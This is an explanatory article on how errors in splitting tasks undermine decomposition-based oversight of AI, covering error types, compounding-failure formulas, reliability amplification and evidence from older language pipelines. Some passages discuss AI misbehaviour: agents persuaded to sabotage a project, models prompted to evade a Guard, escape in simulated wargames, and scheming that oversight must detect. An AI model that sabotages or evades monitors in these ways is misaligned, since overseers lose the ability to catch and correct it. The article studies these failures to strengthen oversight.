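# How Decomposition Errors Affect Task-Splitting Oversight of AI

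## What a fixed decomposer is and how it can go wrong

Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge directly. One of its oldest ideas is task decomposition. A person or a program splits the work into parts small enough to judge, people or models solve and check each part, and a last step combines the results into one answer or verdict. A decomposition error is a fault in the split, and it can make the final result wrong even when every part is correct.

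Training a machine-learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing, but for many tasks nobody can reliably grade the finished product. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the examples of designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. Judgments about small pieces of such a task might still be combined into a training signal for the whole. This requires a person who can identify the smaller components of a given piece and can do the smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

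OpenAI's illustration splits "defend a collection of servers and routers" into three subtasks: consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The third would be easy to forget, and without it a defence could pass both remaining checks and still fail against an attack that reaches a server through a router.

It is unsettled how many real tasks split this cleanly. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that splitting helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question whether AI safety research meets even this modest condition. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also leaves open which tasks can be usefully split.

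### The roles, and one example

A fact-checking system might turn the claim "drug A cut deaths more than drug B in patients over 65" into three subclaims: "drug A cut deaths", "drug B cut deaths" and "the patients were over 65".

The decomposer is whoever or whatever makes that split. Each subclaim goes to a worker, who looks for evidence, often without seeing the other subclaims or the original sentence. An interface is a point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input, and the next stage receives only what the earlier one wrote down. Recombination joins the workers' answers, and the simplest rule is to accept the claim if all three subclaims hold. The overseer is the person or AI that judges the work and supplies approval, a verdict or a training signal. One person or model can fill several of these roles.

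Now put invented numbers on it. Suppose every trial enrolled only patients over 65, and count the deaths each drug prevented per 100 patients.

| Prevented by A | Prevented by B | Subclaims, in order | Verdict | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | true, true, true | accept | true |
| 2 | 4 | true, true, true | accept | false |
| 3 | 0 | true, false, true | reject | true |

If *a* and *b* are the two effects, the claim is that *a* is larger than *b*, but the subclaims are only that each is larger than zero. So although no worker made a mistake in any row, the split leads to accepting a false claim when B works better and rejecting a true claim when B does nothing.

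### Fixed and adaptive splitting

A fixed decomposer splits a task in a way that someone chose in advance, and nothing the workers return can change the split. The clearest cases are hand-written. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use extra computing when a model answers, describes a software-writing system that always goes through design, coding, code completion, review and testing. The survey lists several advantages of this approach: the model does not have to plan, results vary less, and designers can add a checking step for a known weakness. The drawback is that every input gets the same list of subtasks. Letting a model write the split for each question avoids this, but models sometimes skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones.

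A split that a model writes can be as fixed as a hand-written one. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) studied "plan-and-execute" systems, in which a planner model writes a list of steps once and an executor model works through them. In the paper's running example, the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The planner writes its list before it is clear whether finding the mug will take one look or a search of every cupboard. If that step is too hard for the executor, the whole task fails. The paper's alternative, also called ADaPT, first gives the executor the entire task and calls the planner only when the executor reports failure. Each new subtask then goes through the same procedure, down to a depth limit.

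With GPT-3.5 on a simulated shopping site, an agent that planned once succeeded on 17% of tasks, an agent with no separate planner on 32%, and ADaPT, which splits tasks on demand, on 44%. In a crafting game, the figures were 27%, 19% and 52%, respectively. A fixed plan was therefore worse than no separate planner on the shopping site but better in the crafting game, while ADaPT did best in both.

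But ADaPT splits a task only when a worker reports failure. In the drug example, all three workers return correct answers, so nothing prompts anyone to look at the split again. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a more ambitious version in which the splitting is itself a task that workers can reason about and revise.

### Three families of systems

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it, recursively, into small and mostly self-contained subtasks. The non-profit Ought, which later tried the idea out with people, introduces it on the project page *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own, and each copy can delegate in turn. In a later primer, Ought calls programs that describe how to break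 a task down "recipes". Iterated amplification adds training. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human *H* receives a question, poses a subquestion, gets an answer from a copy of the model *X*, repeats this a set number of times and then answers the original question. Amplify<sup>H</sup>(*X*) denotes the human and the copies working together. *X* learns to predict the answers of this composite, which makes *X* a better assistant and so improves the composite. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as continually training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model.

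Split-and-verify checkers are more modest and already in wide use. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes the usual fact-checking pipeline. A language model breaks a text into subclaims, a search finds evidence for each one, a verifier model scores from 0 to 1 whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the scores. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply, and count the text as supported when the result is above 0.5. If the verifier gives all three drug subclaims 0.95, the combined score is 0.95 and the false claim in the table's second row passes. If it gives "drug B cut deaths" 0.05 and the other two 0.95, as might happen in the third row, the combined score drops to about 0.14 and the true claim fails.

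Agent scaffolds are the code and prompts around a model that divide its work, route messages and call tools. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models, with agents that adapt to feedback and intermediate results. A common design has a planner and several workers. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its Research feature, where a lead agent plans an investigation and creates parallel subagents, each with a separate context window (the text a model can take in at once). Each subagent receives an instruction, searches, and returns a summary of what it found, so only limited information passes in each direction.

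The early experiments on iterated amplification avoided the problem of bad splits altogether. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a hard-coded algorithm on five toy tasks. One task was to apply a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, many times over. To apply it 2*k* times, apply it *k* times and then *k* times again:

σ<sup>2k</sup>(x) = σ<sup>k</sup>(σ<sup>k</sup>(x))

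That split is an identity, so correct answers to the parts guarantee a correct answer to the whole task. The model learned such tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on the true answers. This is good evidence that the training loop works when the decomposer is correct. But as Christiano and colleagues wrote, it provides no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

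### Five ways to split a task wrongly

Fact-checking researchers and agent researchers have separately listed decomposition errors, using different names for much the same problems. Most of these errors fall into five types.

The simplest error is omission, where the split leaves out something the whole needs. If it drops "the patients were over 65", the system checks a claim about everybody. Hu and colleagues found an example in VeriScore, a splitter that keeps only statements a search could verify. Given a passage about a Russian fighter aircraft, it dropped the closing sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

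In the drug example as it stands, the subclaims keep nearly all the content but lose "more than", because it belongs to neither drug alone. This is a lost relation, and Hu and colleagues list causal, comparative and contrastive links among those that splitters drop. Comparisons seem especially difficult. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, reports that they are hard because a system has to split the claim around its quantities and then reason over those quantities together. The same loss occurs in mathematics problems. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues reduced it by telling the stage that listed the quantities to keep "every relationship stated between them".

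Lost context occurs when a single subtask omits information its worker needs to interpret it. For example, "The patients were over 65" doesn't say which patients. One worker may find a trial of drug A in the elderly while another finds that drug B cut deaths among forty-year-olds, and both will have answered the question as worded. Examples in the lists by Hu and colleagues include stray pronouns, partial names and phrases like "this event". In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) found the same fault in checkers that sort every claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. Every slot can have supporting text even when the pieces support only neighbouring claims. Instructions to agents can also lack context. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite Anthropic's experience that vague requests to subagents led to duplicated searches and gaps.

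A splitter can divide a claim too finely or not finely enough. If it turns the drug claim into "drug A exists", "some patients took drug A" and "some patients died", it creates work without getting closer to an answer. If it passes the sentence on whole, the worker still has the original problem. *QuanTemp* records both errors, and in each case the wrong split led to a wrong verdict. There may also be no generally correct size, since a split that suits one worker can be wrong for another. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that verifiers did not perform best at the fineness a given splitter happened to produce, and proposes training the splitter to suit the verifier.

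The last kind is wrong order or dependency. Suppose someone repairs the drug split by adding a fourth subtask, "compare the two effects", which needs the results of two others. If the scaffold starts all four at once, the worker doing the comparison won't have those results. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give a more serious example in which an agent managing a database deletes the backup before the data transfer has finished, so it can't restore the data if the transfer fails. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) groups such cases with missing prerequisites and circular reasoning. They are sometimes easier to catch than the other four kinds. In the system that *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes, a step that starts too early receives incomplete input, and an automatic check then stops it. That system can repair a task cut too finely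 or too coarsely only with a new plan.

The borders between these are not sharp. One could call the missing comparison an omitted fourth subclaim, and nothing much hangs on the label.

### Why checking the parts does not reveal the fault

A worker error is a wrong answer to a correctly posed subtask. If drug B did cut deaths and a worker reports that it did not, a second worker who repeats the search has a fair chance of finding the mistake. Repeating the search doesn't fix a decomposition error, because the second worker gets the same subclaim and gives the same correct answer. People often blame the wrong source for an error. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* describes this problem in scores that measure how well evidence supports a model's text. The scores count against the model that wrote the text, although some of the error comes from the splitting step. The two kinds of error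 can also cancel. In the table's second row, a worker who wrongly rejects "drug B cut deaths" turns a wrong verdict into a right one.

A fault also need not cause a visible failure. The split is equally bad in all three rows of the table, but the verdict in the first row is correct. If the first-named drug won in most of a tester's examples, the tester would rate this system highly. In a real case from Dey and Collomosse, a system labelled a claim as supported and the benchmark scored the label as correct, but the text the system cited supported a different date.

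An overseer who sees only the subclaims and their answers cannot tell the first two rows apart, because both show the same three subclaims, each correctly marked true. Any verdict based on that material alone has to be the same in both rows, so it is wrong in one of them. Better workers or a second overseer with the same view would not help, because the missing information is in the original claim. Anyone who reads that claim next to the three subclaims can notice, without any medical knowledge, that nobody compared the drugs.

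Checking whether the parts add up to the whole is easy for one sentence, but for a large body of work it may be the same judgment that was too hard to begin with. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Each paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, but all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave. An overseer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will greatly underestimate the risk. Recombination is the hard part in this example, although Bowkis and colleagues write that most existing oversight schemes treat it as straightforward.

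In iterated amplification, the human who combines the answers also knows the question, which seems to be an advantage, but that human has nothing to check the result against. Christiano and colleagues state that the method has no outside measure of a good answer; the goal is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the answers. If the human habitually forgets to compare the drugs, *X* learns to give answers that skip the comparison. Training then discards the tree of subquestions, and with it the record of where the comparison was left out.

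## How errors add up in chains and trees of subtasks

Suppose a task splits into *n* subtasks, all of them have to come out right, and each worker independently gets its subtask wrong with probability *e*. All *n* workers succeed with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>n</sup>, so the whole fails with probability

P(fail) = 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

With ten subtasks and an independent 2% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is 18.3%. When this chance is small, it is close to the number of subtasks (*n*) times the error rate (*e*).

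This counts only worker error. Let *d* be the probability that a decomposition error ruins the result even though every worker is right. Success now takes a sound split as well as *n* correct answers:

P(fail) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

A common remedy for worker error is to give each subtask to several workers and take the majority answer. With three workers, the majority is wrong only if at least two workers are wrong. The probability of this is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 0.12% when *e* is 2%. The table gives the chance that the whole ten-part task fails.

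| Workers per subtask | Perfect split | 5% decomposition error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 5.1% |

Voting is very good at removing worker error, and the MAKER system used it to complete more than a million steps without a mistake. But adding voters can't bring the last column below 5%, because they all receive the same faulty subtasks. Going from three workers to five takes twenty more answers per task and gains about one percentage point, while halving the decomposition error with three workers gains two and a half points.

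### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

The 2% and 5% are only illustrations, and the formula counts all failures equally, although an overseer usually cares more about accepting bad work than about rejecting good work. For example, a checker might split a claim into ten subclaims and accept it only if all ten pass. If the claim is true and the split is sound, one worker's mistake is enough to reject it, so with a 2% error rate per worker, the checker rejects 18.3% of true claims. It accepts a false claim with one false subclaim only if the worker checking that subclaim errs and the other nine do not, which happens 1.7% of the time.

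Now suppose that for 5% of false claims the splitter drops whatever made the claim false, as with the drug comparison, and leaves ten true subclaims. The checker then accepts the false claim if the workers judge all ten subclaims correctly, which happens 82% of the time with one worker per subclaim and 99% of the time with three. More accurate judgments therefore make this fault slightly more harmful. Overall, three-way voting cuts wrong rejections of true claims from 18.3% to 1.2%, but it lowers wrong acceptances of false claims only from 5.7% to 5.1%. Someone who tested the checker mostly on true claims would see a large improvement and could miss that it still accepts false claims almost as often as before.

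### Trees have many splits

In factored cognition, workers can split their own subtasks again, and each split is a new opportunity for a decomposition error. If every question above the bottom level has *b* subquestions and the tree is *D* levels deep, the number of splits is

1 + b + b<sup>2</sup> + … + b<sup>D−1</sup> = (b<sup>D</sup> − 1)/(b − 1)

A tree that splits each question into three subquestions, to a depth of four, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 splits and ends in 81 questions that workers answer directly. If each split goes wrong 1% of the time, the probability of at least one bad split in the tree is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 33%. Adding one more level raises the number of splits to 121 and the probability to 70%. To keep the probability at 5% in the smaller tree, the decomposer could get only about one split in 780 wrong.

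This estimate is probably too pessimistic for many trees. Small questions may be easier to split than large ones, and a fault far down may not change the final answer. If faults in the lowest row of 27 splits never mattered, the 33% would drop to 12%. But neither reason applies to the top split, because it divides the largest and least familiar question and everything below depends on it.

### Which kinds of independence matter

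The product formula assumes that errors in different subtasks are independent, but this assumption matters little. The chance of failure can't exceed *d* + *n* × *e*, which is 25% in the ten-part example, however the errors are correlated. If worker errors tend to fall on the same tasks, the overall failure rate is lower than the formula predicts, because several errors then spoil only one task.

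A similar bound holds for chains in which each step depends on the previous ones. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, study a system that proposes several possible next actions, selects one, and repeats this for at most *L* steps. If the chance of a bad step is at most ε in every situation the system reaches, the whole run fails with probability at most *L* × ε. The proof requires this limit on the error at each step, but it does not require the steps to be independent. A system that gets most of its accuracy from repeated voting has such a limit only if the votes are independent.

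The second sort of independence matters much more. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic result about majority voting, says that the majority vote of a large enough group is almost always right if each voter is right more often than not. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, by Shapley and Grofman, states the theorem for equally competent voters who decide independently. If half of the 2% worker error instead comes from subtasks that mislead everyone, three-way voting leaves a failure rate of 9.8% over ten subtasks, compared with 1.2% for independent voters. On a subtask that 60% of workers get wrong, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. How often real models make the same mistakes is an empirical question.

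### One decomposer, one recurring fault

A fixed decomposer is a source of common-cause error. A 1% average error rate could mean that it makes mistakes at random, or that it mishandles every comparison and nothing else. In the second case, the 33% figure for the tree is misleading because every tree with a comparison fails and the rest succeed. Rerunning the same decomposer will not fix the trees that failed.

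Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 amplification paper, drew this distinction for whole agents in *Universality and security amplification*. An agent that turns destructive on one random day in a million is manageable, since a large group is unlikely to contain two such agents at once. But if an argument reliably persuades the agent to sabotage the project, ten copies shown that argument will all become saboteurs. Christiano calls this an "attack", but a question that a decomposer always splits badly also makes every copy of the decomposer fail, even without an attacker.

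Sunkaraneni and colleagues put this into their model as a "blind spot". If α is the chance that one attempt produces something useful, and α varies between situations, then the chance that *k* attempts all miss is the average of (1 − α)<sup>k</sup> over situations. As *k* grows, this average falls towards, but not below, the share of situations where α is zero. For example, if each attempt succeeds half the time on 80% of tasks and never on the other 20%, a single attempt succeeds 40% of the time overall. Applying that 40% to every task would give a 1.7% chance that eight attempts all miss, but the true chance is 20.3%.

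Their experiments include SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks with hidden tests. The small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks with one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and an automatic selector that could not see the hidden tests picked a correct one on 76.4%. So the selector captured most of the gain available from repeated sampling. On the other 21% of tasks, it had no correct attempt to choose. Some of those tasks may be true blind spots, and the model might have solved others with more attempts, but eight attempts are too few to tell which are which.

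### Some errors are harmless

The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If later stages correct or ignore half of all worker errors, the effective error rate is 1% and the ten-part task fails 9.6% of the time. Decomposition errors can also be harmless, so *d* counts only those that change the result. For example, the drug split in the previous section was always faulty but often gave the right verdict.

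Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested which errors later stages absorb by inserting faults into a system that works out value-added tax on cross-border sales. Each case takes five decisions: the type of product, which country's rules apply, the rate, whether there is an exemption, and whether the buyer has to account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos kept the decisions, tools and checks the same and changed only how many workers shared the decisions, from one to five.

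Timeouts and a failure of a shared tool did little damage in any arrangement. In the one-worker version, restarting after a fault even raised accuracy 16 points above its normal level, presumably because a restart is also a second try. A single invented record in the correct format did far more damage, lowering accuracy in every arrangement, and most in those that divided the work most finely. A scaffold can detect a timeout and respond to it, but a well-formed false record looks like any other input. A decomposition error is more like the false record, since each subtask it produces can be well formed.

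Adding hand-offs sometimes reduced failures, though. With no faults inserted, one worker was right in 72% of runs, five narrow workers in 77%, and the two arrangements in between in 83% each. The single worker's first error tended to be about which country's rules applied. With five workers, the first error tended to come at the last decision, which depends on all the others. The intermediate arrangements' lead over five workers fell short of the threshold Santos had set in advance, and the pilot used only 40 synthetic cases and one family of models, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of workers. The contrast between visible faults and well-formed false ones seems more likely to hold in other settings.

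### When one mistake spoils every later step

In a chain, a mistake can also put later workers in a situation nobody prepared them for. This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions determine which situations it meets next, so it may meet ones the expert never demonstrated. They showed that the bound on its losses then grows with the square of the task's length.

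*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the result in a compact form. If an expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner guesses that action wrongly with probability ε, then over *H* steps its extra loss is at most of the order of

min(H, εH<sup>2</sup>)

The learner makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>. If it never recovers, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, *H* − *t* + 1 in total. Summing over *t* gives an expected loss of roughly ε*H*²/2 when ε*H* is small. With an error rate of ε = 1%, the learner loses an average of about 0.5 steps out of 10, 2 out of 20 and 37 out of 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

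The number of spoiled steps can grow with the square of the chain's length. This is consistent with the product formula, which gives the probability of at least one mistake. That probability grows roughly in proportion to length and then levels off. The product formula is enough for a verdict that is simply right or wrong, but when an agent is changing files or spending money, how much it does after the first mistake also matters.

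The quadratic growth occurs only in a chain where the learner cannot recover from mistakes, so it does not apply to workers who answer separate questions in parallel. Even in such a chain, it need not occur if the learner gets help in the situations it actually reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes methods that let the learner influence which situations the expert demonstrates. These methods can keep the expected number of mistakes nearly proportional to the length of the task. The paper's method, DAgger, outperformed earlier ones at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

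Asking the expert does not always stop errors from compounding. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs environments in which certain situations force errors to compound, and DAgger can't do better there than plain copying. Asking the expert is also sometimes unnecessary. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites a result by Xu and colleagues on a method that trains the learner against a second model, which tries to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. This method improved the error's dependence on length from quadratic to linear.

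A fixed plan has much the same problem as the copying learner. The planner writes step seven for the situation it expects after step six, and if step six goes differently, step seven may be useless or harmful. ADaPT replans after a reported failure, which resembles the expert's corrections.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano had worried about the product formula since 2016. The CeSIA textbook's chapter *Iterated Amplification* retells his example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a system combines ten of the model's decisions, any one of which can ruin the result, the system fails 9.6% of the time. The combined system is more capable than the model but less reliable. In iterated amplification, this happens in every round. If each round multiplies the failure rate by ten, a model that starts at one failure in a million fails more than half the time after six rounds.

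Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for the opposite process, which turns an agent that usually works into one that works much more dependably. His proposal starts by sampling three agents. They discuss the decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. He assumes that, with probability ε, an agent actively works against the others rather than just making a mistake.

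If each of the three agents is bad with probability ε = 1%, two or more are bad 0.03% of the time, which is of order ε². Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one in a third of those cases, and the total failure rate would be about 1%, the same as for a single agent. Any improvement therefore depends on the two good agents recognizing each other's proposals as good. If they always do, the failure rate falls to 0.03%. If they only halve the bad agent's chance of winning, it is about 0.5%, which is still proportional to ε.

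That difference determines whether the method can offset the errors that repeated amplification adds. If each decision has a 0.1% failure rate, combining ten raises the rate to 1%. A three-agent vote with perfect recognition then reduces it to 0.03%, below the starting rate. With the weaker recognition, the vote reduces it only to 0.5%, so each full round multiplies the failure rate by five. Even with perfect recognition, ten decisions followed by the vote turn a failure rate of ε into roughly 300ε², which is an improvement only when ε is below about 1 in 300.

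It can be impossible to tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random among 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. If the good copies of the agent can't agree on an answer or tell a good one from a bad one, nothing gets the failure rate below 1%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues later proved a formal version, in which more samples don't help if every option but one is sound and the selector has no information about which one is unsound.

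They also calculated that if a judge comparing a good option with a bad one chooses correctly with probability 1/2 + σ, then *r* independent comparisons multiply the bound on the selection error by e<sup>−2rσ²</sup>, where e is the mathematical constant. In one experiment on software repair, extra information about the code raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09. With that increase, cutting the bound a hundredfold would take about 280 independent comparisons instead of over 1,400.

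A sequence of decisions is harder than a single one. Three good agents may each propose a sensible first step based on a different plan. Once the group takes one of those steps, only the agent that proposed it knows what should come next, and if that agent fails later, the other two can't take over. Christiano argues that the agents need to build a shared plan that any of them could continue. Voting on decompositions would run into the same difficulty. There are many good ways to split a task, so three good decomposers may produce three different lists of subtasks, and a mixture of the three could be worse than any one list.

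The agents must also have similar abilities. The group has almost a 3ε chance of including at least one bad agent, and if that agent is much cleverer than the others, it may win the argument. Discussion takes time that each agent could have spent on the decision itself, so some of the capability gained by splitting is lost. The scheme also depends on an agent's failures being rare on every input. On an input where most copies fail, it makes failure more likely, for the same reason that ordinary voting does.

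### Can training remove the errors?

In iterated amplification, a model also learns from the composite's answers, and this learning can change the error rate. The 2018 experiments, which used a hand-coded decomposer, provide some evidence on this. Besides the permutations, the tasks were to work out a variable's value from a list of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the root of a tree.

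At the start of training, the model answers at random, so by the product formula a composite that relies on several of its answers should almost never be right. Christiano and colleagues describe how the model can still learn. It starts with some very easy questions that the decomposer can answer without help. Questions one step harder then have reliable subanswers, so the model can learn those next, and so on. Each training example uses only one level of splitting, so the answer to a deep question does not depend on dozens of unreliable steps at once. Ideally, the model has become good at each kind of subquestion by the time the composite relies on the answers.

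The experiments included a learned decomposer of sorts. A second model, *H*′, learned to imitate the algorithm's subquestions and its way of combining answers, and then took over most of the work of producing training data. *H*′ needed tens of thousands of examples, while learning the tasks directly from true answers took tens of millions. Any errors *H*′ made were not bad enough to stop the main model from learning. But the splits it imitated were correct by construction, so the result concerns *e* and how many examples it takes to copy a decomposer, not *d*.

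Richard Möhn adapted the code from these experiments to study what happens when the overseer sometimes fails. Möhn wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs a separate reliability step or whether training alone is enough. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports the encouraging result that the trained model became more reliable than the overseer it learned from, although that overseer was partly built from copies of the same model. Möhn warned that such a small experiment yields few insights and that mistakes had made some of the other results useless.

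The result is plausible when errors are scattered. If 2% of the training answers are wrong in no particular pattern, the simplest rule that fits the data is often the correct one, and a model that learns this rule will not reproduce the errors. But a fixed decomposer that always drops the comparison makes errors in a consistent pattern, which the model can learn as if it were correct.

### Chains of overseers

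The product formula appears again when the links of the chain are themselves acts of oversight. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model each link as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to evade it. They rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used for chess players, under which a Guard rated *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini rated *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

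p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

A chain succeeds only if every link does, so its probability of success is the product of the links' probabilities. Adding links makes each gap smaller but adds factors to the product. Suppose the overseen model is 500 points stronger in general ability, but the game favours the Guard by 200 points, leaving a gap of 300. A single link succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each link succeeds 43% of the time and both together 18%. With two in between, each link succeeds 55% of the time and all three together 16%, so the best chain has two links. If the game favours neither side and the gap is 400, a single link succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two 6%, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success.

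Engels and colleagues fitted the model to results from language models playing four games. They estimated the following success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of links.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
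| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Engels and colleagues also consider a case where developers repeat the whole procedure at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. Even if each round had only a 10% chance of failure, the chance of avoiding failure altogether would drop below one half by the seventh round.

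These are extrapolations from fairly simple games, played by models prompted to deceive. The experiments tested only single links, and Engels and colleagues note that real links may depend on each other in ways that make errors compound or fade. The model also has no counterpart to *d*. It gives the chance that the Guard wins each game, on the assumption that winning means oversight succeeded. If the game tests for the wrong thing, the Guard can win at every link and the last model in the chain can still be unsafe.

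## Evidence from older language-processing pipelines

Before large neural networks became standard, programs that handled text usually passed it through a fixed series of tools. A sentence splitter cut the text into sentences and a word segmenter cut the sentences into words, so both were fixed decomposers. A part-of-speech tagger then labelled each word with a category such as noun or verb, and a parser identified which words depended on which. The text then went to the application, such as a translator.

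These pipelines are useful for studying decomposition errors because linguists had already marked up large collections of text by hand, so each stage's output could be compared with a correct answer.

### Replacing one stage with the right answer

In the standard experiment, researchers run a later stage twice, once on the earlier tool's output and once on human-verified ("gold") input. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in score is the drop caused by the earlier tool's errors.

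Li and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Sentence Boundary Augmentation For Neural Machine Translation Robustness* to separate bad splits from other mistakes. Their system transcribed English TED talks, split the transcript into sentences and translated each into German. It could get a word wrong ("whether" for "weather") or end a sentence in the wrong place. Li and colleagues aligned the automatic transcript with a human one and swapped their sentence boundaries, which produced one transcript with only wrong words and another with only wrong boundaries. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

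| Words | Sentence boundaries | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 33.0 |
| Automatic | Correct | 31.0 |
| Correct | Automatic | 28.7 |
| Automatic | Automatic | 25.8 |

Bad boundaries lowered translation scores by 4.3 points, and misheard words lowered them by 2.0. Together they lowered scores by 7.2 points, slightly more than the sum of the two. The speech recognizer was fairly accurate, with an error rate of 5.5%, and with a worse one, misheard words might have done more damage than bad boundaries. Still, most earlier efforts to make translation robust had focused on errors in the words.

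Not splitting at all was worse. *Where's the Point?* (2023) reports that translation models trained on single sentences lost 16.3 BLEU points when they received a whole paragraph at once. They did best with splits like those in their training data, so the best segment size depended on the model, as it does for claim verifiers.

### Small averages and large exceptions

*Køpsala* (Hershcovich, de Lhoneux and colleagues, 2020) describes a parser for 17 languages, scored roughly by the percentage of links between words that it gets right. The paper compares the parser's scores on gold (reference) sentence and word boundaries with its scores on boundaries from two widely used tools, Stanza and UDPipe. Excluding four languages whose data came from several collections, scores were on average 2.00 points lower with Stanza and 2.32 points lower with UDPipe.

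The losses behind this average varied widely by language. With Stanza, Swedish lost 0.1 points and the median language 0.6, but Arabic lost 4.0 and Tamil 12.2. Tamil accounts for almost half of the total loss across the 13 languages and had by far the smallest training collection, about 400 sentences. With UDPipe, Arabic lost 8.3 points and Tamil 8.6.

Some languages, such as Hebrew, are much harder to split into words than others. One written unit in Hebrew can contain several words, and the script usually omits vowels. Brusilovsky and Tsarfaty (2022), in *Neural Token Segmentation for High Token-Internal Complexity*, give a four-letter string that can mean "in their shadow", "their onion" or "in the image", depending on the sentence. They ran the same parser on the output of three segmenters, including their own, CATS, and on gold segmentation.

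| Segmenter | Hebrew: words | Hebrew: parse | Arabic: words | Arabic: parse | Turkish: words | Turkish: parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 100 | 84.8 | 100 | 81.9 | 100 | 66.9 |
| CATS | 95.8 | 79.2 | 98.6 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 64.4 |
| Stanza | 93.2 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 72.2 | 98.1 | 63.9 |
| UDPipe | 85.2 | 64.1 | 94.6 | 73.6 | 98.3 | 64.3 |

Part of the loss is automatic, because a link counts as correct only if the words it joins are correct. But that can't explain the Arabic results, where Stanza split words more accurately than UDPipe but the parser did worse with Stanza's output. The same thing happened with finding names in Hebrew text. A splitter that scores higher on splitting accuracy can therefore make the final result worse.

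Speech transcription shows a similar problem. *Project MOSLA* (Hagiwara and Tanner, 2024) recorded two years of online language lessons. Its pipeline found where each utterance began and ended, identified the language, and then transcribed the speech. Automating the first two steps raised the share of wrong characters from 16% to 31% in the Chinese course, from 23% to 34% in the Arabic and from 27% to 33% in the Spanish. With gold boundaries but automatic language identification, the rates were 17%, 28% and 27%. Boundary errors therefore caused nearly all of the increase in Chinese and about half in Arabic. The segmenter scored best on Chinese and worst on Spanish, even though the total increase in wrong characters was largest in Chinese and smallest in Spanish. Three courses are too few to establish a pattern, but in these three the segmenter's own score would not have predicted the harm.

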